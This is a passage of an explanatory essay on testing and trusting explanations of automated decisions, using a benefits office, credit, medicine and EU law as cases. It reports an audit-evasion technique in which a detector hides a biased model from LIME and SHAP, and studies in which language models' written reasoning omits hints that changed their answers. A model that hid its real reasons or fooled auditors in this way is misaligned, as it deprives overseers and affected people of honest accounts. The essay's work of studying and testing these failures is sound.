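A reason can also be true but leave out something important. Witzel and colleagues distinguish an explanation's soundness (whether it is correct) from its completeness (whether it covers the whole process). American credit law requires some of both. A lender's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered and may not omit a principal one, according to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023). In 2022 the consumer finance regulator warned that explanations based on approximate models, such as LIME's, might not meet this standard.

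### What the common tests can miss

A deletion test applies the same idea to a ranked list of inputs. The tester removes or scrambles the inputs at the top of the list, which should change the score a lot, and then those at the bottom, which should barely change it. The test is unreliable when two inputs carry the same information. If the model refuses a claim whenever either the document count or the income history shows a missing payslip, deleting only one of them changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Like SHAP, deletion can also create impossible claims, and the model's scores for them may reveal little about how it treats real ones.

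The deletion test can also be circular. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out that if the inputs are altered in a certain way, the test becomes the same calculation as LIME or SHAP and gives that method a perfect score. Another version, called "remove and retrain", trains a new model without the top-ranked inputs. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) object that many people who use explanation methods have no access to the model. Retraining also produces a different model from the one that refused the claimant.

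In a planted-cause test, the tester knows the right answer because she built it in. She could train a copy of the benefits model to refuse everyone who has recently moved, then check that the tool lists the address change. A tool that finds one strong cause may still miss a hundred weak ones that act together, as they did in Amazon's résumé model. The scoring can also be too lenient. Rawal and colleagues consider a formula that gives two inputs weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Common measures compare only the order and sign of the weights, so they would give full marks to an explanation that rated the first input a hundred times as important as the second. With images, testers have often credited an explanation for pointing to the right part of the picture, whether or not the model used that part.

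Comparing several explanation methods is easier because it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but methods that alter claims in the same unrealistic way can all be wrong together. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. An office would then see fewer conflicting explanations, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the explanations are true.

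### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results conflicted. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the refusal only if given the first explanation.

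The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 inputs, and stronger still on news articles, where each word is an input. For the articles, most pairs of methods put the same word at the same rank in fewer than a tenth of the top 11 positions. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they ranked whole regions, but the rankings from two methods that rank single pixels were almost uncorrelated.

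Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods are designed to answer different questions. SHAP and a counterfactual search led to different advice for the benefits claimant, though both described the network correctly. But users often treat the results as competing answers to one question and think they have to choose between them.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When SHAP was one of the options and participants saw a conflict, they chose it two-thirds of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one result matched their intuition. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two measured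 how well an explanation fits the model. The group was small, but intuition is a poor guide when looking for bias, because an explanation that attributes a decision to missing payslips will seem more natural than one that attributes it to a postcode.

### A biased model that looks harmless

Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP rely on look like no real case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this to disguise a biased model. They trained a detector to tell real cases from altered ones and combined it with two rules:

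*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks real, and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise.

Here *f* is a biased rule that decides by race alone, or by gender alone in the credit data, and *ψ* is a harmless rule that uses an unrelated input. The system applies *f* to real people, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure *ψ*.

| Data | Disguise worked against LIME | Disguise worked against SHAP | Real decisions unchanged by the SHAP disguise |
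|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime rates by community | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The disguise counted as working in a case if it moved race or gender out of first place in the explanation. It worked less well against SHAP than against LIME. When the harmless rule used two inputs instead of one, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on the crime data. The disguise against SHAP also changed some decisions about real people, while the one against LIME changed none (last column).

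A provider could hide a postcode rule in the benefits model in this way, much as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. A cryptographic commitment would not expose the rule, because the detector would be part of the committed file. But an auditor who counted results by group would notice at once, because the biased rules gave the favourable result to one group and never to the other. A subtler bias would be harder to detect by counting.

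Rawal and colleagues have since built a test that uses only real cases. Suppose the tool gives missing payslips as the reason for a refusal. The tester finds the five past claims most similar to this one when compared only on missing payslips. If the model refused only three of them, the reason predicts its decisions poorly. If it refused all five of the claims closest in postcode, postcode is the better reason. The researchers rebuilt the disguise in ten versions and used each test to choose between the true explanation and false ones. Their own test identified the true one every time, while one deletion test failed in three versions and another failed in seven.

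This is a real repair, but on the easiest kind of bias, in which one input determines the decision. The inventors also ran the trial themselves and wrote the competing explanations by hand. Because the test measures how well an input predicts the decision, it may not be able to distinguish a cause from another input that closely tracks it.

A provider can also manipulate an explanation without a detector. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that the way a data set encodes race changes how much importance SHAP assigns to race. Before training, a provider could choose an encoding that lowers race in SHAP's ranking, such as one racial category against all the others. An auditor who receives the finished model and data cannot undo that choice, however many cases she runs SHAP on.

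Several counterfactual explanations may be true of the same decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that a provider can select one that leaves out a sensitive attribute. If either a different nationality or one more payslip would have reversed a refusal, the letter could mention only the payslip. Adding a payslip and rerunning the system would confirm that explanation, but the letter would still conceal discrimination. The office can guard against this by deciding how it will select explanations before it sees any claims, and by giving auditors every counterfactual that the search found.

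Improving these methods is unlikely to remove the risk entirely. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, cites a proof that a provider can pass off an unfair model as fair, even when everyone can see its predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations without inspecting the model. The review adds that explanation audits can still be useful in practice.

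### When attributions are no better than guessing

Methods such as SHAP can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties. In a complete method, the points add up to the difference between this score and the average score of the reference cases:

Σ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the reference cases.

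If a model only adds up the separate effects of its inputs, a linear method gives each input the points that its own effect would earn alone. SHAP has both properties.

A model with one input shows the difficulty. Suppose that the score depends only on monthly income, that reference claims average 30 points and that a claimant scores 80. SHAP must give income 50 points. It gives 50 whether earning slightly more would raise her score or lower it, so the figure cannot tell her which way to go. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens generally. For any attribution and any behaviour near the claimant, some model has both. It follows that for any test based on the attribution alone,

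sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting an effect that exists and specificity is the guaranteed chance of reporting none when there is none. A user who wants to be sure of detecting 80% of effects must accept that she may raise false alarms in 80% of the cases without one. She could do as well by ignoring the model and raising an alarm at random 80% of the time.

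The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the input must vary over a range around the claimant's value, with some reference cases outside that range, so the theorem applies to income but not to a yes-or-no input such as a recent address change. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in almost any way near one claim and differently elsewhere. Neural networks usually are. The additive benefits formula is not flexible in this way, and most attribution methods describe such formulas correctly.

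The guarantee also covers the worst model of a given type, and trained networks might be less extreme. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods based only on small changes sometimes did much better on tables, but on images they also did about as well as guessing.

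Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing directly, by changing the input and running the model. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a 5% change in an input can move the output by more than 1%, and that the output never changes faster than the input. Under their formula, five runs at random values would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of detecting such an effect. For ten inputs that may change together, they estimate that a chance above 90% would require roughly 20,000 runs. A small network can complete these quickly, but a large language model would need much more computation.

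*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that no ranking of closely correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here appears to mean that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. Suppose that missing payslips and irregular income nearly always occur together. One training run may produce a network that relies on payslips, and another an equally accurate network that relies on income. A faithful ranking would have to change between the two networks, so it would not be stable. The office could give up completeness and report the two inputs as tied. Otherwise, its refusal letters may start giving a different main reason after routine retraining, even though each letter correctly describes the network in use.

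### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

A language model that writes out its reasoning needs a different test, because its reasons are sentences rather than weights. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it. The tester then checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

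*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that such cues changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. In a further experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints more often, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

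Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates are not inevitable. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, from only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency to 53.9% for hints that invited models to agree with the user.

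These percentages are less exact than they look because they depend on a judgment about what counts as mentioning a hint. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. None of the figures covers the leading models of late 2026.

Young's keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, an office that stored only the final answer would lose much of the evidence.

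*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating an unmentioned hint as proof of false reasoning. Any short account of a long computation leaves something out, and the steps it does include may still have determined the answer. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but it would be little help to a claimant whose postcode had changed the decision, because she would want to challenge the omitted influence.

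A stronger reply is that incomplete reasoning can still reveal a great deal. Young attributes this argument to Baker and colleagues. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post by the evaluation group METR, whose title describes written reasoning as potentially "highly informative" despite its unfaithfulness. The argument is most convincing for tasks that a model cannot do without writing out intermediate steps. For example, a model may need to write down monthly totals to work out whether six months of irregular wages exceed a legal limit, and an official can check those totals. A prejudice against a postcode needs no such steps, so it can affect the decision without appearing in the text.

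The office can test whether the model's answer depends on its stated reasoning by editing that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young describes, cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed, and found large differences between tasks. An official could change "two payslips received" to "six payslips received" in the model's text and let it finish from there. If it still refuses the claim, the payslips were probably not the reason. For the parts of a decision that follow fixed rules, the language model could instead write a short program, which an ordinary computer then runs. Lyu and colleagues used this approach so that the stated steps would produce the answer. It doesn't work for questions that nobody can turn into code, and the model could still make mistakes when translating the claim into code.

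### Whether reasons help people find mistakes

Even a true explanation is of little use to an official if it makes her worse at spotting wrong decisions. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that supposedly interpretable models could make people less able to detect and correct the models' mistakes. They also cite Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists misunderstood common explanation tools and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. Explanations can help, as when developers used LIME to discover that a text classifier relied on message headers. But those developers were looking for faults in the model, while an official with 20 refusals to confirm is looking for a reason to close each file.

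The office can measure how the tool's reasons affect its own staff. It takes 200 old claims that were wrongly refused, mixes them with correctly decided ones, and shows officials the tool's reasons for half of them. If officials catch 60 of 100 errors without the reasons and 45 of 100 with them, the difference of 15 percentage points is about 2.1 standard errors. It is therefore probably not due to chance, and the office should not show officials those reasons.

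The planted errors should include some that the extracted reasons reveal and some that they hide. If the software has miscounted payslips, a true reason such as "four payslips missing" shows officials where the mistake is, so they should catch it more often. If the model has refused someone because of her postcode but the tool gives her income as the reason, the mistake stays hidden. A test with only one kind of error would make the tool look much better or much worse than it is.

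### What to run before relying on a tool

SR 11-7, the former American bank guidance, advised banks to use a variety of statistical tests because any single one "is rarely sufficient". O'Shaughnessy argues that the same advice suits explanation methods. For the benefits office, a reasonable set might look like this, with invented limits that it would fix before seeing any results:

| Check | What the office runs | When the tool fails |
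|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The tool ten times on each of 100 refusals | The main reason changes for more than 5 |
| Planted cause | The tool on 100 refusals by a test model that refuses recent movers | It leaves out the address change in more than 5 |
| Change and rerun | The same claims with the named input set to another realistic value | The score moves differently from the prediction in more than 5 |
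| Comparison with real claims | Rawal and colleagues' test on the named inputs, then on postcode and age | The inputs that the tool left out predict refusals better |
| Retraining | The tool on two equally accurate versions of the model | The main reason often changes and the tool reports no tie |
| Effect on staff | The experiment with planted errors | Officials catch fewer errors with the reasons |

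If a language model writes its own grounds, the office would plant a hint instead of a cause. It could add a note to 100 files saying that a colleague expects the claim to fail, then count how many decisions change and how many of the written grounds mention the note. It should also run the files twice without the note, because some decisions may change by chance.

Most of these checks take little computing time for a small model. Ribeiro and colleagues measured three seconds per LIME explanation on a laptop, and at that speed the 1,000 runs of the repetition check would take 50 minutes. The planted-cause and retraining checks require the provider's help.

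A tool that passes the checks will still be wrong about some claims, so the office can rerun each week's 20 refusals with the named input changed before it sends the letters. If a letter would give irregular income as the reason for refusal, but the score stays above 70 with regular income, the office should not give that reason. It also has to repeat the full set of checks for every new version of the model.

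## Deciding whether a system without reliable reasons may be used

If no explanation tool passes such checks, the benefits office has to decide whether it may use the model at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions that can seriously harm people, organisations should replace opaque models with interpretable ones, which people can read directly, such as the additive formula or a short rule list. Because people can read the model itself, they don't have to rely on a separate explanation that could be false.

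### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. When the data is a properly prepared table of meaningful inputs, such as incomes and payslip counts, simple methods often do about as well as complex ones. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The researchers gained more from reading their models, which helped them find mistakes in the data. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model that Rudin had helped to develop won a prize, and she reports that interpretable models did as well as the opaque ones.

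She suggests that this happens because many different models usually fit limited data about equally well, and a large set of them probably includes a readable one. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) confirms that additive models with similar accuracy can show quite different patterns. So, as with retrained networks, the reasons a claimant receives may depend on which model the developer happened to choose.

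The claimant with irregular income and a recent address change shows what a readable model can and cannot copy. Let *I* and *A* be 1 if a claim has irregular income or a recent address change, and 0 otherwise. The formula

score = 30 + 20*I* + 10*A* + 20*IA*

gives exactly the network's four scores of 30, 40, 50 and 80, and its last term openly states that the combination costs 20 points. With 100 inputs, however, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and a model that needs hundreds of them is no longer readable.

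Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes 16 classification tasks from drug research in which opaque models were more accurate by only a limited margin. It also describes a study of public policy data that found no direct trade-off, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. Boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees into one opaque model, generally beat neural networks on tabular data. The office should therefore compare a readable model with both boosted trees and the network it was offered.

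*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tables. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as refusing or paying a claim, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of the data did not predict which would do best, so the office would have to try several. The paper compared only interpretable methods, so it does not show how much accuracy an office would lose by giving up an opaque one.

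The case is weaker for images, because deep networks generally do best where there is plenty of data. Rudin's counterexample is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical sparrow. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on, though harder to train. A viewer can see which parts the network matched, but the network still measures similarity with a learned computation that nobody can read.

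There is even less evidence for text. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that using only interpretable models is often a severe limitation. A readable list of word weights cannot distinguish "the landlord owes the tenant" from "the tenant owes the landlord", whereas a language model usually can. One compromise is to have a language model turn letters into a table of facts, which an official can check against the letters, and then apply a readable rule to the table. The New York project's data included free-text repair tickets, and its most accurate models used a few meaningful inputs.

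Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would make organisations that introduce an opaque model report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule is easier to apply, but a provider selling an opaque model has little reason to build a good interpretable one, so an independent tester should build it. Suppose the tester runs both models on 2,000 claims and they disagree on 40, of which the opaque model gets 22 right and the interpretable model 18. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time, so the office using the system would have no good evidence that the opaque model is better. If the office decides 10,000 claims a year, however, a real difference of one percentage point would mean 100 more wrong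 results a year.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors routinely use treatments that nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being sure why it helps. A convincing explanation can also support a bad treatment. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Some ethicists conclude that a hospital should choose whichever model does best in a proper trial, since a model that is easier to understand but misses more tumours harms patients.

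The alternative to a model is often a person's unaided judgement, which may be worse. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods.

But a model's performance, unlike a drug's chemistry, depends on where it is used. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that did very well at first and then much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. It had relied on traces of a particular X-ray machine, which an intensive care unit used mostly for very ill patients. Testing at other sites exposed this fault without any explanation from the model. Rudin believes that an interpretable model would have exposed it too, but the case is at least as good an argument for testing a model wherever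 a hospital plans to use it as for requiring interpretability.

Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) object in *Machine learning in medicine* that methods for appraising drugs do not fully cover models that make decisions in place of clinicians. Treating a model's recommendation like a human instruction also undermines some of the precedents that courts use in negligence cases. These are reasons to demand more than a successful trial, but they don't show that the trial is poor evidence.

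The analogy with medicine is weakest for benefits decisions. Whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on the hospital's rules, and a biopsy can usually settle the question. But a claimant is entitled to money only under a rule, and a refusal is correct only if the rule's conditions for refusing are met. A trial can show that the model usually agrees with officials who apply the rule, but someone still has to apply the rule to the individual claimant.

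### Understanding a system through its purpose and results

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no system is wholly beyond understanding. Whoever deploys a system has judged it fit for some purpose and can be asked why. Outsiders can examine its goals, its design and the alternatives its developers rejected, and they can measure its inputs, outputs and effects. If an organisation cannot say why it considers its system adequate, Kroll calls that malpractice rather than a property of the technology.

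The director of the benefits office may be unable to explain a score of 74, but she can still explain why the office set the threshold at 70, what error rate it accepted and who approved it, so the system's opacity does not excuse her from doing so. Kroll also thinks validation should reject some accurate predictors. A lending model might learn that well-dressed applicants repay more often, but good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. The office can easily reject this predictor if clothing is a column in a table. If the model works from photographs, testers first have to suspect that clothing affects its predictions and then design an experiment to find out.

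Kroll opposes an individual right to explanation, partly because explanations of single decisions can miss unfairness to groups. That is a good reason to require group statistics as well as individual explanations. Without an explanation, a claimant who is refused may understand what the system is for and how often it errs, and still not know what to dispute.

### When an explanation is worth its cost

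Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, start from the observation that explanations take time. New doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors mostly do not, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more. Society tends to demand an explanation when three conditions hold:

1. The decision affects someone other than the person who made it.
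2. Somebody could do something useful with the knowledge that it was wrong.
3. There is some reason to suspect an error, such as a doubtful input, a strange result or a decision-maker with something to gain.

All three conditions hold for a claimant who sent six payslips and learns that the office counted two. The third is harder to meet for someone whose postcode lowered her chances, because without an explanation she may have no grounds for suspicion. An office that uses an opaque model should therefore not wait for claimants to provide grounds for suspicion.

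Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider two substitutes for explanation. A theoretical guarantee, such as a proof that a lottery followed its rules, works only where people can state both the problem and the solution formally. Statistical evidence works where people can define a good outcome in advance and can tolerate some bad ones while the evidence accumulates. Explanation is most useful where the goal is partly undefined or the inputs may be wrong.

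Statistics about a system's decisions cannot show whether any one decision is correct. If 95% of an office's refusals to pay are correct, that figure applies equally to all 20 people refused this week, including the one who should have been paid. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* makes the related point that people need to know the rationale for an outcome before they can challenge it.

Defenders of opaque models reply that human reasons are unreliable too. Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards. An official may refuse a claim because she disliked the claimant's tone, and then cite his savings. But a tribunal can check whether his savings exceed the limit and whether the rule makes that a ground for refusal. If so, his savings can justify the refusal even if they did not cause it. Hidden prejudice may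 still have led her to look harder at his file than at others. With only an opaque model's score, the tribunal has no stated reason to check, unless an official finds a ground for refusal in the file herself.

### Four questions

These arguments lead to four questions that an organisation can answer before it adopts an opaque system. The last row of the table gives the option that the answers support.

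| | Benefits refusal | Tumour detector | Spam filter | Prediction of reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an official decide the case from the evidence without the score? | Yes, from the file and the rules | Usually, by reading the scan | Yes, by reading the message | A judge can decide on release, but no evidence settles what the person will do |
| Can anyone verify the outcome later? | Yes, from the file | Yes, by biopsy or from later illness | Yes, in seconds | Only for people who are released |
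| Can the organisation reverse an error? | It can repay money but not restore a lost home | It may be too late to treat a missed tumour | Yes, if it keeps the message | It cannot give back time in jail |
| Does the law require individual reasons? | Usually | Seldom for a single scan | No | Often |
| Favoured option | Opaque triage, then an independent decision | Use on outcome evidence, with a biopsy before treatment | Use on outcome evidence | An interpretable model or none |

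If the law requires individual reasons, an opaque score cannot be the ground for a decision. Either an official must find a ground in the evidence, or the organisation needs a readable model. If no official can decide without the score, the organisation depends on evidence of outcomes, both for the people it accepted and for those it turned down. If errors cannot be reversed, it needs stronger evidence and a second check before the irreversible step. A readable model lets people object to the factors it uses, but they still need outcome evidence to know whether it predicts anything.

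### The benefits refusal

With opaque triage, the model pays the claims it scores below 70 and sends the other 20 a week to an official, who decides them from the file without seeing the score. This works less well once the official realises that she receives only suspicious claims, because she then knows that each file has a high score. The office can mix in 20 ordinary claims, which doubles her work to six hours and forty minutes a week but still fits into the officials' spare time. The office also still has to check a sample of approvals for wrong payments.

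Building an interpretable replacement takes a skilled analyst and repeated trials, and the result may be slightly less accurate. If it only selects claims for officials to read, 100 extra false alarms a year would add about 17 hours of work. If developers keep adding inputs, the formula can become too complicated for anyone to follow. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that simple models may also reach acceptable accuracy by fitting the majority and neglecting minorities, and Amsterdam stopped Smart Check even though staff could understand how it worked. An official would still be needed even if the score were readable, because the factors that raise it, such as address changes, may not be grounds for refusal under the benefit rules.

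Relying on outcome evidence alone takes almost no staff time, but about one person a week is still wrongly refused without being given a reason. The evidence also becomes outdated when the claims change. Deciding claims without a model would require more staff, because the officials' spare hours cover only about half the claims. Without them, late payments could do as much harm as wrong refusals.

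### The tumour detector

Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* describes a Boston hospital that, by early 2020, ran all its 50,000 yearly screening mammograms through a deep-learning model and gave the results to the radiologist. Prindle Institute's *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI* reports on a trial by Google and Imperial College London in which a model did better than a single doctor and about as well as pairs of doctors.

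Suppose 300 of the 50,000 women screened each year have cancer, and an opaque model finds 90% of the cancers while a readable one finds 85%. The readable model would miss 15 more cancers a year. If a trial showed such a gap, choosing the readable model would be hard to justify, especially as a biopsy can confirm a suspected tumour before anyone treats it.

Outcome evidence requires a trial at each hospital and a new one when the equipment changes. It also takes time to collect, because a missed cancer may go undetected for years. If the opaque model's detection rate fell to 85%, the Boston-sized programme would miss 45 cancers a year instead of 30, almost three standard deviations above the usual number. A hospital that performs 6,000 mammograms a year would miss about five instead of four and could not distinguish the increase from chance, so small hospitals need to pool their results.

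A radiologist could also read every scan before seeing the model's result. This takes as much of her time as reading without the model, but the model may catch something she missed. The protection weakens if she reads scans less carefully because the model will also check them, or if the hospital lets the model clear scans that nobody reads. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and models more accurate together. The hospital could test this on old scans. Using no model avoids new kinds of error, but the hospital would then need a second radiologist to match the accuracy of two readings.

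### The spam filter

Outcome evidence alone is enough to justify using a spam filter. Users can find wrongly blocked messages in the junk folder and move them back. A readable list of word weights would be easy to produce, but spammers could avoid the listed words. Having a person independently judge every message would defeat the filter's purpose. Without a filter, people would spend time deleting advertisements.

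A spam filter becomes less accurate as spammers change their wording, and its errors become permanent if the software empties the junk folder. The harm from an error also depends on the mailbox. If claimants e-mail their payslips to the benefits office, a payslip filtered as spam could lead to a refused claim, so an official should check the junk folder before anyone counts a payslip as missing.

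### The prediction of reoffending

Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with three rules learned from data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. The two methods had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if published. The comparison therefore shows that courts gained no accuracy from the secrecy, though three rules may not match every complex model. In other studies Rudin cites, however, interpretable methods predicted reoffending about as well as standard ones.

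The short list also reduces clerical errors. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three answers. A defendant can see that the list counts his sex against him and ask a court whether that is lawful. A judge can see that the list leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects many judges do not know this. An Idaho law, one of O'Shaughnessy's case studies, requires broad transparency about the models and data behind such tools.

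Outcome evidence is too weak to justify using an opaque tool for pretrial detention. Suppose a tool rates 300 of 1,000 defendants as high-risk, the court detains them, and 140 of the 700 released are arrested again. The court learns that 20% of the low-risk group were rearrested, but it cannot observe what the 300 detained defendants would have done if released. If 60% of them would have been rearrested, the court detained 120 people needlessly, and if only 30% would have been, it detained 210 needlessly. Even for those released, rearrest is only a rough measure of crime, since it also depends on where the police patrol.

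Using an opaque system to flag cases for human review fails when the reviewer has no independent way to check the result. An official can check a flagged benefits claim against payslips, but a judge has no document that shows what a defendant will do next year. The judge's review may amount to deciding how far to trust the risk score.

An interpretable model costs little to run, but it becomes outdated as policing changes, and judges may come to treat its three rules as facts about the defendant. Without a tool, judges make the predictions themselves. Their estimates may be inconsistent, and their errors are just as hard to observe. A court that stops using its tool should keep recording whom judges release and what happens afterwards, because otherwise it cannot tell whether their decisions have become better or worse.

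## Giving reasons to the person affected

The benefits office has to write to the 20 or so people it refuses each week, whichever system it uses. They need to know enough to decide whether to appeal and what to dispute. European and American laws differ in what the office must tell them, but none of the laws discussed here makes an exception for complex models.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

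An Austrian woman, known in court papers as CK, applied for a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator refused because an automated assessment by a credit-scoring firm, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to disclose nothing more, and lost in 2019. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing further. CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the General Data Protection Regulation required.

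The firm had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score suggesting her credit was very good, which could hardly explain why the operator refused her. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed at least her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

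In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision system works and of the result it gave them. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The right exists to help people contest decisions, so a benefits office could not just send a claimant a printout of its neural network's calculations. An organisation also cannot refuse to explain a decision because its calculations are complex.

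The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the benefits office can produce even for an opaque model. But the court said only that the Vienna judges could accept such an explanation, not that any counterfactual would do. A selectively chosen one could still conceal discrimination.

The firm must describe what it actually did, which matters for CK because the information it sent her did not match her refusal. If the firm withheld the profile it gave the operator, she is entitled to see that profile and to be told why it differed from the result she was sent. The same requirement makes it risky for an office to send reasons from a post-hoc tool without testing them.

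A firm that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access where it would reveal a trade secret. A claimant can therefore receive a short explanation while a judge checks it against the formula, but only if she pursues the dispute that far. More than five years after the 2019 ruling, CK's case still had to go back to Vienna because the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

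### When an official signs the decision

The right that CK used covers only decisions that software makes alone. An office might try to avoid it by having an official sign every refusal. The CJEU limited a related way of avoiding the right in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A benefits claimant could make a similar argument about an official who confirms each refusal in 40 seconds. If the official reads the file and reaches her own decision, the right probably does not apply.

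Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act covers many of these mixed decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give her this right. Because the explanation must cover the decision as well as the software, the benefits office would have to tell her the official's ground for refusing her.

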